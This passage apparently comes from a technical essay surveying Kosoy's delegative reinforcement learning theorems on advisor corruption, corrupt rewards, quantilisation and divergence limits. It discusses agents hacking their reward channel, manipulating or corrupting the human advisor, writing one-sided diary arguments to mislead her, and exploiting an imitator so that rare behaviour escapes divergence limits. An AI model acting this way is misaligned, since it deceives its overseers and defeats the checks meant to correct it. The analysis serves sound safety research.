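Kosoy treats sabotage of the channel, manipulation of the advisor and replacement of the advisor by another entity as a single irreversible event. After it, the advisor's choices can be anything, including whatever misleads the agent most.

No agent could cope if corruption were bound to happen early, so the theorem requires corruption to be *avoidable*. This means that some policy approaches the best possible value as t grows and avoids corruption for D(t) steps with a probability approaching 1, where D(t) grows faster than t. For example, D(t) could be t × ln t, which is about 6,900 steps for t = 1,000. Everything after that contributes only a thousandth of the total value. The definition therefore allows corruption to be inevitable in the long run, provided that it can be delayed until it has little effect on the agent's objective, though it may still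 matter to the people affected.

One reader argued that this definition is almost empty for events that do no lasting harm, but the argument misreads the condition on D. The reader took D to grow more slowly than t, while the definition requires the opposite. Suppose a brick will hit the agent in round 2 unless it dodges. An agent that stands still for that round loses almost nothing over a long horizon and avoids the brick for one step. The reader concluded that, with D(t) = 1, the brick counts as avoidable even though it is certain to hit this agent. Under the actual definition, D(t) is far greater than 2 for long horizons, so an agent can show that the brick is avoidable by dodging it but not by standing still.

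The theorem limits how much value the agent loses, but it doesn't guarantee that the advisor stays uncorrupted. Once the agent has learned all it needs from her, it may corrupt her if doing so doesn't reduce the true reward. She has to rely on her reward function to count being manipulated as a loss.

### Acting as if the worst would follow

The advisor must also help keep herself uncorrupted. Kosoy requires her to be β-rational in a modified problem, where the agent starts to minimise the true reward as soon as corruption occurs. Until then, she must treat every risk of corruption as a risk of the worst possible future.

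Suppose a robot can give its owner a sales pitch that has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting her, and that the best value is 0.8 and the worst is 0. Even if the pitch is otherwise harmless, its loss in the modified problem is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When the robot delegates, an owner with β = 100 picks the pitch with a probability of at most exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. With β = 1,000, the upper bound is exp(−80).

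This condition lets Kosoy reuse the theorem for an incorruptible advisor. In the modified problem, the reward is fixed from the moment of corruption, so a corrupt advisor cannot change it, and the agent can therefore learn the problem. Any policy does at least as well in the real problem as in the modified one, because real corruption need not lead to the worst outcome. Since the agent can avoid corruption while losing almost no value, the best possible values in the two problems approach each other as t grows. A policy that is nearly optimal in the modified problem is then nearly optimal in the real one, and β still only has to grow faster than t^(2/3).

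Delegation would help the robot that misread its owner in a workshop with a faulty sensor. If the robot could delegate its moves to the owner while they were both in the study, an owner who knew about the sensor would keep the robot there, and it would learn not to leave. But an owner who did not know about the sensor might send the robot to the workshop.

### Measuring the advisor's reluctance

Kosoy immediately conceded that her condition seems much too strong in general. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know enough to detect the corruption and continue without the advisor. Even an agent that had learned nothing could usually do better than the worst possible policy. In November 2017, she replaced the condition with a more general one in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*.

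The new version starts from what the advisor does. It assigns each action a number L, which we can call her reluctance, such that

probability of a = exp(−β × L(a)) × probability of her likeliest action.

Her most likely action has a reluctance of 0, and an action she would never take has infinite reluctance. Any behaviour fits this equation, so it assumes nothing about her. The assumption is that for every policy the agent could follow, her total reluctance is at least the total real loss V − Q. Both totals give later steps less weight, and her total may fall short by an amount that vanishes as t grows.

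A policy's real losses add up to exactly the difference between its value and that of the best policy. If the advisor shows little reluctance toward a policy overall, the policy must therefore be nearly optimal, and the agent can use the advisor's reluctance in place of the losses when it decides whether to act or delegate. The rest of the proof and the exponent hardly change.

The old condition had to hold at every step before corruption, but the new one applies to the whole course of events, so strong reluctance early on can make up for bad advice later. In the simplest case, the agent can corrupt the advisor only through an action she would never take. Her reluctance toward any policy that includes this action is infinite, so what she does afterwards no longer matters, and Kosoy no longer needs to assume that the worst follows.

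The new condition also covers *partial corruption*, where the advisor still gives useful advice but has become less careful. Suppose her reluctance is at least the real loss while she is sound, but may fall short of it by up to δ once she is corrupt. Before she is corrupted, she must then show enough extra reluctance to cover all the harm this shortfall could cause later. If corruption comes early, the extra reluctance has to be about δ × t.

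For example, suppose that t = 1,000 and that flattery makes an owner overlook any loss of up to half a unit of reward. Half a unit is about 0.0005 of the total value, so δ = 0.0005. A robot that relies on her advice could lose half a unit at every step, or half of the total value in total. To prevent this, she must resist the flattery as if it reduced the reward by an extra 0.5. If flattery only made her overlook a twentieth of a unit, an extra 0.05 would be enough. She can also spread the extra reluctance over several steps by resisting each of a series of compliments.

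This treatment is more realistic than a sudden switch from sound to corrupt, but it requires the owner to foresee how a compliment will affect her later judgement. The people most easily corrupted by flattery will probably not foresee this.

### An advisor who does not know everything

So far, the advisor has known the true environment. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic, and a corollary of the theorem weakens it. The advisor now has beliefs about which environment she is in, and she is β-rational given those beliefs. The agent must regard her as *calibrated*, meaning that if it learned she gave an environment a probability of 90 per cent, it would give it 90 per cent too. A Bayesian agent then does nearly as well as any policy could, judged by the advisor's beliefs.

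Suppose one of two actions, a and b, leads to a trap, and the advisor is 90 per cent sure that it is b. The agent learns to take a, which has an expected value of 0.9 under the advisor's beliefs, the highest those beliefs allow. If the advisor is wrong, the agent ends up in the trap.

If the environments that the advisor considers possible pose no such dilemma, a second corollary gives the stronger guarantee that the agent does nearly as well as possible in whichever of them is real. For example, an advisor may want a robot to deliver parcels quickly but not know which of two safe roads is faster. Once the robot knows what she wants, it can time its trips on both roads and learn which is faster.

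### What the theorem asks of the advisor

A soft maximiser, such as a Boltzmann-rational advisor, gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. Everitt objected that an agent relying on such an advisor will therefore enter a trap with positive probability, and that its regret will grow linearly. Kosoy agreed that this is true of a fixed policy. An agent with the same chance p of entering a trap at every horizon t loses at least about p × t units. But in Kosoy's theorem, both the agent and the advisor change their behaviour with the horizon. The chance of entering a trap goes to zero as t grows, so regret grows more slowly than t.

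The reply is correct, but it requires the advisor to be extremely careful. An advisor with β equal to t^(2/3) would be slightly too careless for the theorem, even though at t = 1,000 the probability that she presses a button that destroys the entire value is at most exp(−100). A person who presses that button by mistake once in a million decisions, whatever the horizon, has a β of at most about 14, so the theorem does not apply to her. She might still be a good advisor in practice. If the agent delegates to her 1,600 times, as in the button example, the chance that she presses the fatal button is only about 0.16 per cent.

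The advisor's ordinary choices are a greater difficulty, because her most likely action must always be the best one given her beliefs. Someone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to find the best move, but even a strong player's most likely move is often not the best. If an advisor habitually chooses the second-best action, the agent cannot find out that this is a mistake. Kosoy herself calls the requirement rather strong in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*.

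The advisor must also discount the future in the same way as the agent. Kosoy expects her results to hold for other kinds of discounting besides exponential, but the advisor and agent would still have to share the same discounting. Skalse and Abate regard the usual restriction to exponential discounting as a serious limitation of research on inverse reinforcement learning.

One of the agent's hypotheses must also describe the advisor's behaviour correctly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), a robot that has learned how unreliable a person's demonstrations are can ask her to compare options instead. The agent in Kosoy's theorem could learn the advisor's β in a similar way, but only if one of its hypotheses includes the right value.

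Kosoy's later overview of her research, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes wider problems with this kind of theory. An agent with limited computing power can usually consider only hypotheses it can simulate, so it cannot assume that one of them describes the real world. If an environment may contain traps, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in general. The overview still lists traps among the key unsolved problems and proposes a different method for learning a user's values.

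In October 2017, Kosoy had already required less of the advisor by letting the agent see the reward. The advisor then only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of picking a nearly optimal one.

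## Treating corrupt states as traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the agent sees the reward for itself, so it no longer needs a β-rational advisor. But the reward may be corrupt, possibly in the same states where the advisor's judgement fails. The essay treats every corrupt state as a trap, so an advisor who keeps the agent out of traps also keeps it out of corrupt states, including the one with the taped screen.

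### An advisor who only knows the dangers

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. Kosoy sorts actions by how fast their loss, V − Q, shrinks as the discount factor γ approaches 1 and one unit of reward becomes a smaller share of total value.

| Actions | Loss as a share of total value | Loss in units of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | does not shrink to zero | grows in proportion to the horizon |
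| A₀ (safe) | at most of order 1 − γ | at most a fixed amount |
| A₁ (nearly optimal) | at most of order (1 − γ)² | at most of order 1 − γ |
| A₂ (even closer to optimal) | at most of order (1 − γ)³ | at most of order (1 − γ)² |

The set A₀ contains A₁, which contains A₂. In the three-button example, pressing the idle button loses one unit of reward, so that button is in A₀ but not in A₁. The useful button is in all three sets.

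Let σ(a | s) be the probability that the advisor chooses action a in state s. She is *ε-sane*, for some ε between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold in every state:

- σ(a | s) > 0 only if a is in A₀(s), so she never takes a fatal action
- σ(a | s) > ε for at least one action a in A₁(s), so she has some chance of taking a nearly optimal one.

An advisor is ε-sane for any ε below one half if she knows which button is fatal and tosses a coin to choose between the other two. She may prefer the idle button, as long as she sometimes presses the useful one. The agent can do much better than such an advisor by comparing the rewards of the safe buttons itself. Kosoy notes that if the agent always delegated, its regret could grow in proportion to the horizon.

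ε-sanity is stricter than β-rationality in one respect, because an ε-sane advisor must never take a fatal action. A Boltzmann-rational advisor takes every action with nonzero probability, and so cannot be ε-sane in an environment where a fatal action is possible.

### Four conditions for an advisor who can be corrupted

An ε-sane advisor gives sound advice in every state, which is too much to expect of someone who can be flattered or drugged. Kosoy therefore defines a local version. Let U be the set of uncorrupt states, and let T(U | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to a state in U. The agent starts in U. The advisor is *locally ε-sane* if four conditions hold in every state s in U:

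1. If σ(a | s) > 0, then T(U | s, a) = 1. The advisor never takes an action that might lead to a corrupt state.
2. If σ(a | s) > 0, then a is in A₀(s). She never takes a fatal action.
3. At least one action a in A₁(s) has σ(a | s) > ε. She has some chance of taking a nearly optimal action.
4. At least one action a in A₂(s) has T(U | s, a) = 1. It is always possible to act almost optimally without risking corruption.

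Outside U, the advisor may recommend anything and the reward may take any value. The cause of a state's corruption does not matter. In the boat race, for example, the lagoon where the agent kept hitting the same targets is a corrupt state because the score there does not reflect what the designers wanted. A human player who always tries to finish the race and never circles in the lagoon could serve as the advisor.

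The fourth condition concerns the environment, not the advisor. Suppose a robot can earn 0.8 per step in the rooms near its dock and 0.9 in the rooms at the far end of a hallway, but a magnet in the hallway permanently damages its reward sensor. The best policy then takes the robot through a corrupt state, so the condition fails. An advisor who protects the sensor will keep the robot near its dock, where it earns 0.1 less per step than it could.

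### Replacing corruption with a dead end

Kosoy rewrites every hypothesis before the agent starts. She leaves the uncorrupt states unchanged and merges all the corrupt ones into a single state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0. The agent then runs the same algorithm it would use for ordinary traps.

For the cleaning robot, a hypothesis that counts the taped screen as corrupt becomes one where taping the screen ends all reward forever. This is much too pessimistic, since the real robot could peel off the tape, and a person swayed by a compliment could recover. But the agent gives up almost nothing through this pessimism, because of the fourth condition.

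Any policy does at least as well in the real problem as in the rewritten one, as in the modified problem for β-rational advisors. The first three conditions ensure that the advisor never leads the agent into the dead end. Together with the fourth, they also make her ε-sane in the rewritten problem, because the fourth keeps the values in the two problems so close that the same actions count as safe and as nearly optimal in both. The theorem for ordinary traps then applies to the rewritten problem, and the best possible values in the two problems differ by at most order 1 − γ.

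### How the agent decides whether to ask

Kosoy sets out the algorithm in full in her 2019 paper, which covers ordinary traps. The agent has N hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. They all start with a probability of 1/N. For each hypothesis, the agent works out an optimal plan that uses only actions the advisor would take with a probability above ε if the hypothesis were true. It then proceeds as follows:

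1. Every T steps, it draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that the plan for this hypothesis prescribes.
3. It checks this action against every *live* hypothesis, meaning every one it has not discarded. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the advisor would never take it under at least one of them, the agent delegates.
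4. It observes the new state, and also the advisor's choice if it delegated, and updates the probabilities of the hypotheses.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following before the T steps are over, then until the next draw it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, or delegates if none does.

Acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis is a standard method called *posterior sampling*, to which Kosoy adds the check and the threshold. The check in step 3 uses only the agent's hypotheses about the advisor, so she isn't consulted. As long as the true hypothesis is live, every action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take. She never enters a trap or a corrupt state, so the agent doesn't either.

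A hypothesis that the agent has discarded can no longer block an action. The threshold also limits how often the agent delegates. When an action fails the check, the advisor would take it with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is following, but never under some other live hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so watching whether she takes the action gives the agent information of at least order η × ε. The agent lacks only ln N units of information, so it delegates at most on the order of ln N/(ηε) times.

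### The robot and the tape again

Suppose the cleaning robot can clean, which shows a mark of 0.8, or tape the screen, which shows a mark of 1. It has two hypotheses, each with probability one half. Under the first, its owner wants a taped screen and the mark is right. Under the second, the taped screen is a corrupt state, so the robot treats it as a dead end. Let ε be 0.1 and η be 0.01.

If the robot draws the second hypothesis, it plans to clean, and it goes ahead because the owner might clean under either hypothesis. If it draws the first, it plans to tape the screen, but it delegates because the owner would never do that under the second hypothesis. An owner who wanted tape would use it with a probability above 0.1, so each time she cleans instead, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by at least a tenth. After at most 44 such delegations, the probability of the first hypothesis is below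 1 per cent, and the robot discards that hypothesis and cleans from then on. The robot loses nothing by delegating, since the room gets cleaned either way.

If the owner wants tape, she will almost certainly put some on the screen during those 44 delegations, which immediately rules out the second hypothesis. There is at most about a 1 per cent chance that she doesn't, in which case the robot discards the true hypothesis and goes on cleaning, with a regret of 0.2 per step.

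The marks are the same in both cases, so the robot's only evidence is the owner's behaviour. It can rely on that evidence only because it assumes she is locally ε-sane. Suppose instead that she tapes the screen by mistake once in a thousand decisions, and that the second hypothesis includes these mistakes. Taping then passes the check under both hypotheses, so the robot will deliberately tape the screen as soon as it draws the first one.

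### Why the hypotheses must agree about the reward

Kosoy also assumes that if a situation is uncorrupt under two hypotheses, its reward is the same under both. Let rₖ(h) be the reward under hypothesis k after a history h. Then rⱼ(h) = rₖ(h) whenever h is possible under hypotheses j and k and leads to an uncorrupt state under both. The reward for a taped screen may still differ between two hypotheses if the situation is corrupt under at least one of them.

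This assumption ensures that the agent can take an uncorrupt reward at face value. After the rewriting, all the hypotheses share one reward function, so the agent can tell how much reward it is getting whichever hypothesis is true. If a plan earns less than the agent expected, that is evidence against the hypothesis the plan was based on.

Without the assumption, the robot might never find out what its owner wants. Suppose one hypothesis gives a reward of 1 for clean windows and 0 for clean floors, another gives the opposite, and neither job corrupts anything. The owner does each job half the time under both hypotheses, which ε-sanity allows. The robot then sees the same things whichever hypothesis is true. A β-rational owner would reveal her preference by usually doing the job she values more, but an ε-sane owner need not, so the robot has to learn what is best from the reward.

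This approach therefore gives the advisor an easier task but requires the reward to be exactly right in every uncorrupt state. If the score is slightly too high in every room, every room is corrupt and the theorem does not apply.

### How large the regret can be

In the 2019 paper, Kosoy shows that the agent's regret, averaged over the hypotheses and measured as a share of the total value, is at most a constant times the sum of four terms.

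| Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|
| The agent discards the true hypothesis | ηN |
| It ends an interval of T steps in an inconvenient state | t̄/T |
| It follows the plan for a wrong hypothesis | √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) |
| It delegates | (1 − γ)T ln N × (1/ε + number of actions)/η² |

The quantity t̄ measures how much reward the agent can lose by making a non-fatal mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. When t̄ = 1, the agent loses roughly one unit of reward from such a mistake.

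A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, but it also makes the agent delegate more often. Longer intervals have a similar trade-off. Kosoy sets η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the interval length T proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms are then of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, η is about 1 per cent and T about 100 steps, up to constant factors. The designers have to choose the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it.

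The essay from 2017 proves a bound of the same order for environments with corrupt states. In ordinary units of reward, regret over a horizon of t steps grows no faster than t^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly like t^(1/4). Making the horizon a thousand times longer therefore multiplies the regret bound by about 178 and the number of delegations by about six.

The 2019 paper also shows how the bound depends on the other quantities. Whichever hypothesis is true, the regret is below C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where C is a constant that the paper does not calculate and

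Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + number of actions) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, three actions and t̄ = 1, this gives

Ξ = (10⁶ × 2.303 × 13 × 2)^(1/4) ≈ 88.

If C is 1, the bound is uninformative until 88 × (1 − γ)^(1/4) falls below 1, which requires 1 − γ to be below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, or a horizon of about 60 million steps. If C is 10, the horizon must be 10,000 times longer. These figures apply to ordinary traps, because Kosoy derived the constant without corrupt states and the 2017 essay gives only the order of the bound.

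The number of hypotheses affects the bound most. If C is 1 and the other values stay the same, the bound becomes informative after about 1,150 steps with two hypotheses, but only after about 5 billion with twenty. An agent in the real world would need far more than twenty. The essay shows that the agent can still learn with infinitely many hypotheses if they can be put in a numbered list, but gives no bound on how long this takes.

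Plaut and colleagues credit Kosoy with showing that an agent can approach the best possible reward even if its mentor is not optimal. They object that her theorem assumes finitely many states, whereas in the real world an agent never sees exactly the same state twice. They add that updating the probabilities of hypotheses is intractable without strong assumptions, such as her assumption that there are finitely many hypotheses. They seem to be mistaken that her bound grows in proportion to the number of states, because the formula for Ξ includes the numbers of hypotheses and actions but not the number of states.

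### Does the result only cover environments without traps?

Michael Cohen suggested in a comment on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the result applies only to *ergodic* environments, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. An ergodic environment has no traps, so the theorem would be almost worthless. Cohen based this on a step in the proof where Kosoy assumes that all states are reachable and discards any that are not, which Cohen objected might leave only a single state.

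Kosoy's proof discards only states that the agent can never reach from its starting state. This is harmless because those states cannot affect its reward. The remaining states need not all be reachable from one another. In her two-state example, the agent can reach the trap s₂ from its starting state s₁ but cannot return, so the proof keeps both states and the environment is not ergodic. Plaut and colleagues list Kosoy's 2019 theorem among the few regret guarantees for environments where some states cannot be reached from others.

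The comment is partly right, because an agent that takes only actions its advisor might take cannot lose long-run value. Any mistake it can still make reduces its reward by only a limited amount, much as in an environment without traps. But this limit results from having the advisor, not from an assumption about the environment.

### Ignorance, intention and human review

Rohin Shah, the editor and main contributor of the Alignment Newsletter, summarised Kosoy's paper in the newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*. He doubted that the focus on traps was necessary, arguing that an AI system seems very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He was more worried about a system that works against people and causes one intentionally.

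Kosoy replied in the comments that most such intentional catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. An agent that hacks its reward channel does so on purpose, but because it doesn't know which states are corrupt. This explanation fits the robot with the tape well, since the robot stops wanting to tape the screen once it has discarded the wrong hypothesis, but it doesn't fit a system that understands what people want and has a different goal.

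Kosoy's other example is a hypothesis that acts like an agent. It predicts correctly for a long time, then makes a false prediction at a critical moment to trick the agent into a fatal action. The agent's hypotheses then disagree about what is safe, so the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice counts against the deceptive hypothesis. This defence works only if the agent has not already discarded the true hypothesis.

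Shah then argued that the main difficulty is having the right hypotheses in the first place. Kosoy did not think this was a separate problem. In Kosoy's view, any system intelligent enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe needs sophisticated models of the world that include people, so modelling the advisor as well is not much harder. Shah still expected the system to have many more hypotheses that lead to capable behaviour than hypotheses that lead to safe and capable behaviour.

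Kosoy's reply is plausible about predicting people, but the algorithm needs more than good predictions. It delegates only if the advisor would *never* take an action under some live hypothesis. A model that gives every human action at least a tiny probability, as neural networks usually do, would let every action pass this check. Designers could replace zero with a small threshold, but the theorem does not cover that change.

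Shah also worried about harmful plans that the advisor does not recognise. For example, an AI system that wants to make paperclips might build a complicated gadget, and the advisor might not realise that it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that an advisor would not build something complicated that she didn't understand, so the AI system could not build it either. Kosoy would also have the advisor keep a written record of her reasoning, which the system would have to imitate.

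This answer works if the advisor can recognise the dangerous step. But the system may reach its goal through many small actions that she might well take herself, such as tightening a screw or connecting a wire. The four conditions must hold in every uncorrupt state, including states that she would never have reached on her own, so if she finds the gadget almost finished, she must still know not to connect the last wire.

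Finally, Shah asked whether delegation makes a system safer than having a person review all its actions, or whether it only reduces the amount of review. Kosoy conceded that the current version more or less does only the latter, provided that the reviewer is rather conservative. The reduction could be very large, however. With the same ten hypotheses as before, C = 1 and a horizon of 600 billion steps, the agent has at most about a 20 per cent chance of delegating more than 3.6 million times, or about six times per million steps.

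But an agent that only does things its advisor might do cannot protect the advisor from dangers she could not avoid herself. In the essay, Kosoy calls the four conditions unrealistic for human advisors. She adds that they assume the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, which makes the theory unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, her ultimate interest.

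## Keeping the agent's behaviour close to the teacher's

Local ε-sanity requires that the advisor never make a fatal or corrupting mistake, but real teachers sometimes do. An agent can still rely on a teacher who rarely makes serious mistakes, provided it doesn't make those mistakes much more often than she does. Designers can try to ensure this by limiting how far the agent's behaviour may depart from hers.

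### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilisation* in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. One of her examples is an agent that has to make money on the stock market. If it maximises its profit, it may cause a crash, which human traders rarely do.

A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution, such as how often a human trader would choose each action, and a fraction p. It then proceeds as follows:

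1. It ranks the actions by the reward it expects from them.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their probabilities in the trusted distribution add up to p.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the trusted distribution.

The actions the quantiliser keeps had a total probability of p and now have a total probability of 1, so each is 1/p times as likely as before. It never takes any other action, so its risk of causing any particular harm is at most 1/p times the risk in the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the trader's actions would cause a crash and p is 1 per cent, the risk is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the actions that cause crashes look the most profitable, and the designers don't need to know which actions they are.

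A smaller p increases the reward the agent expects but weakens the bound. Once p is as small as one in a million, the bound no longer rules out a guaranteed crash.

The bound also weakens if the agent quantilises each decision separately. With p = 0.1, one action can become 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The bound then gives little protection against a harmful plan made of many ordinary steps, such as building the gadget that turns everything into paperclips. If the agent instead quantilises once over whole plans, no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely.

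### One corrupt state in a hundred

Everitt and colleagues apply quantilisation to CRMDPs, their model of corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. They keep their earlier assumptions, including that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

Suppose one of 100 states is corrupt. A higher threshold excludes more mediocre states, but also makes the agent more likely to pick the corrupt one.

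| Threshold δ | States truly worth at least δ | Average true reward, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 or more | 0.8 × 19/20 = 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 10 or more | 0.9 × 9/10 = 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5 or more | 0.95 × 4/5 = 0.76 |

The best threshold is 0.9. The agent then loses at most 0.19 per step, since no agent can get more than 1. With q corrupt states among S states, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/S), and the average regret per step is at most

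1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If two states in a hundred are corrupt, this is about 0.26, while an ordinary learner or a Bayesian agent can lose 0.99.

Picking at random helps because an agent that maximises reward seeks the state that gives the most reward, and that state may well give the most because it is corrupt. If corrupt states were scattered at random, picking at random would not help. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. A quantiliser could therefore give up about 20 per cent of its score and choose from a large range of winning policies.

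Adding random actions to an ordinary learner does not have the same effect. Suppose a sound room has an observed and true reward of 0.99, while a corrupt room has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each room has 100 buttons, 99 of which lead to the corrupt room. An agent that usually maximises observed reward but sometimes presses a random button will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt room and lose about 0.99 per step. A quantiliser chooses randomly between the two rooms rather than among the buttons, so it picks the sound room half the time and loses about 0.5 per step on average.

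In most real tasks, an agent cannot earn a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues therefore also define a quantiliser that samples whole policies. It favours policies whose reward comes from many states, because otherwise it might only choose among routes to the same corrupt state. The regret bound for this agent is often weak, and the agent is impractical because it has to evaluate every policy.

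### Limiting how much time the agent spends in unusual states

Kosoy has extended quantilisation to Markov decision processes in which the agent knows how its actions affect later states. The trusted distribution is a *reference policy* σ, such as a person's behaviour. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with less weight on later steps. Each state has a hidden penalty, which may be zero, and the agent knows only that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most 1.

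The agent prepares for the worst case, where the whole penalty falls on the state that it visits most often relative to the reference policy. The penalty in that state can be as high as 1/Z_σ(s), so the agent's average penalty is Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s). It therefore looks for the policy π that maximises

average observed reward − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)),

where η determines how cautious it is. The logarithm of this largest ratio is the *Rényi divergence of order infinity*:

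D∞ = ln max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

The divergence is zero if both policies divide their time the same way, and infinite if the agent visits a state that the reference policy never visits.

Suppose a cleaning robot can divide its time freely among three activities, and η is 0.01. Its owner sometimes leaves tape on the screen by accident.

| Activity | Observed reward | Owner's share of time | Robot's share of time |
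|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 0.5 | 79% | 0% |
| Mopping | 0.8 | 20% | 95.2% |
| Leaving tape on the screen | 1 | 1% | 4.8% |

The robot mops about 4.8 times as often as its owner, and it leaves tape on the screen about 4.8 times as often too. This is the same as ordinary quantilisation with p = 0.21. If a taped screen has a true reward of 0, the robot's average true reward is 0.76, compared with 0 for a robot that always tapes the screen.

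Finding such a policy doesn't take much more computation than ordinary planning. Kosoy first proved that an algorithm can approximate it in polynomial time, and then showed in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) that an algorithm can also find it exactly in polynomial time. Both results assume that the agent already knows the environment and what fraction of time the reference policy spends in each state, so they don't cover learning.

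### When doing nothing is also dangerous

An advisor who avoids every trap may still face a catastrophe that could occur at any moment. Each step of delay then loses some long-term value, so she is locally ε-sane only if she already takes the best possible action against the danger. Kosoy relaxes this condition in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning).

The essay divides the uncorrupt states into *dangerous* states, where a catastrophe is still possible, and *safe* states, where someone has averted it. In a dangerous state, the environment and the advisor may each go wrong with a small probability δ at every step, which can lead to a catastrophe or a corrupt state. Apart from these failures, the advisor must avoid fatal and corrupting actions and have a probability above ε of taking the best action. In a safe state, she must never lose long-term value. Kosoy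 considers this reasonably realistic. It requires that the agent can bring about some state of the world that the advisor would endorse and that leaves no catastrophe only the agent could prevent.

Let τ be the average number of steps that the best policy needs to reach safety, and t the planning horizon. In the most interesting cases, τ is much shorter than the horizon, and so is the average time until the advisor or the environment goes wrong. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of total value, is then at most of order

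δ × τ^(1/4) × t^(3/4).

In the essay's example, an advisor has to enter a code of n binary digits to prevent a catastrophe. Each time she adds or deletes a digit, the catastrophe occurs with probability 1/n⁵. She recognises the right code when she sees it, but she types at random. With 30 digits, she needs on the order of a billion steps, and the risk at each step is about one in 24 million, so the catastrophe will almost certainly occur before she finds the code. Someone who knew the code could enter it in about 30 steps, at a total risk of about one in 800,000.

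The agent starts with a fixed list of candidate codes. It can type one of them and let the advisor decide whether to enter it. Kosoy's theorem implies that, as the number of digits n grows, the agent's chance of a catastrophe shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), while the advisor's chance on her own approaches 1. The agent can therefore prevent a catastrophe that its advisor cannot. But the bound falls slowly. Leaving out an unknown constant, it is about 43 per cent for 30 digits and 10 per cent for 10,000.

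Kosoy has also proposed, without a proof, combining this theory with a limit on Rényi divergence from the advisor. If the advisor's behaviour loses long-term value very slowly, any policy close enough to hers should also lose it slowly. The agent would learn the advisor's policy through delegation and look for the best policy within the limit. The advisor would no longer have to be sane in Kosoy's sense, and the theory could cover values that drift gradually as well as states that are either corrupt or not. However, the agent would do only as well as the limit allows, and its regret bound would include a term for how often the advisor falls into traps.

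### The advisor's diary

An advisor who has to take over a half-built nuclear reactor from an agent may not know what to avoid, because she can see the agent's past actions but not the reasons for them. The same is true of an advisor who finds a dangerous gadget almost finished.

Kosoy's answer is to have the advisor keep a diary, in which she explains her reasoning before she acts on any complicated plan. The diary is part of the environment, so writing in it counts as an action. An agent that only does what its advisor might do would then have to write an explanation before building a reactor, and the explanation would have to be one she could have written herself. The advisor could read it before deciding how to continue. Kosoy would build in the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the rest of the world, but has not turned the idea into a theorem.

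The diary gives some protection against manipulation, because the agent cannot use an argument that would never have occurred to the advisor. But Kosoy points out that the agent could still mislead her by writing down every argument she might have thought of for a plan and leaving out all the arguments against it. Kosoy hopes to strengthen the defence with ideas from *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

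A limit on divergence might help here too. Suppose the advisor usually writes down ten arguments, each equally likely to be for or against the plan. She would write ten arguments in favour only once in 1,024 cases. An agent that may do anything she might do could write such an entry every time. If the limit prevents any diary entry from becoming more than 10 times as likely as under her own policy, the agent could write ten arguments in favour in at most about 1 per cent of cases. The limit doesn't help if the advisor habitually ignores objections, because one-sided entries are then close to her normal behaviour.

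### When the agent has to learn what the teacher would do

Designers rarely know exactly how likely a person is to take each action, so they usually train an imitator to predict her behaviour and keep the agent close to the imitator. For language models, developers often limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm whose maximum defines D∞. Limiting the average allows much larger increases in rare behaviour than limiting the maximum. If D∞ is at most 1, an action the imitator takes once in a million cases can become at most 2.7 times as likely. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 1, the probability of that action can rise to almost 10 per cent.

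A stricter measure does not solve the problem if the imitator is wrong about rare or new situations. Suppose an imitator has watched a robot's owner for years in her old house and never seen her tape the screen. It assigns a probability of 0.999 to the hypothesis that she never will, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that she will do so every day after she moves. Nothing she does in the old house can distinguish between the two hypotheses.

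After the move, the robot tapes the screen. The imitator gave this a probability of 0.001, so taping the screen adds ln 1000, or about 6.9, to the divergence. But if the imitator treats the robot's actions as evidence about the owner, it now predicts with certainty that she tapes the screen every day. The robot can then go on taping it forever without adding to the divergence. Its behaviour has a total divergence of 6.9 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the owner, because she would never have taped the screen.

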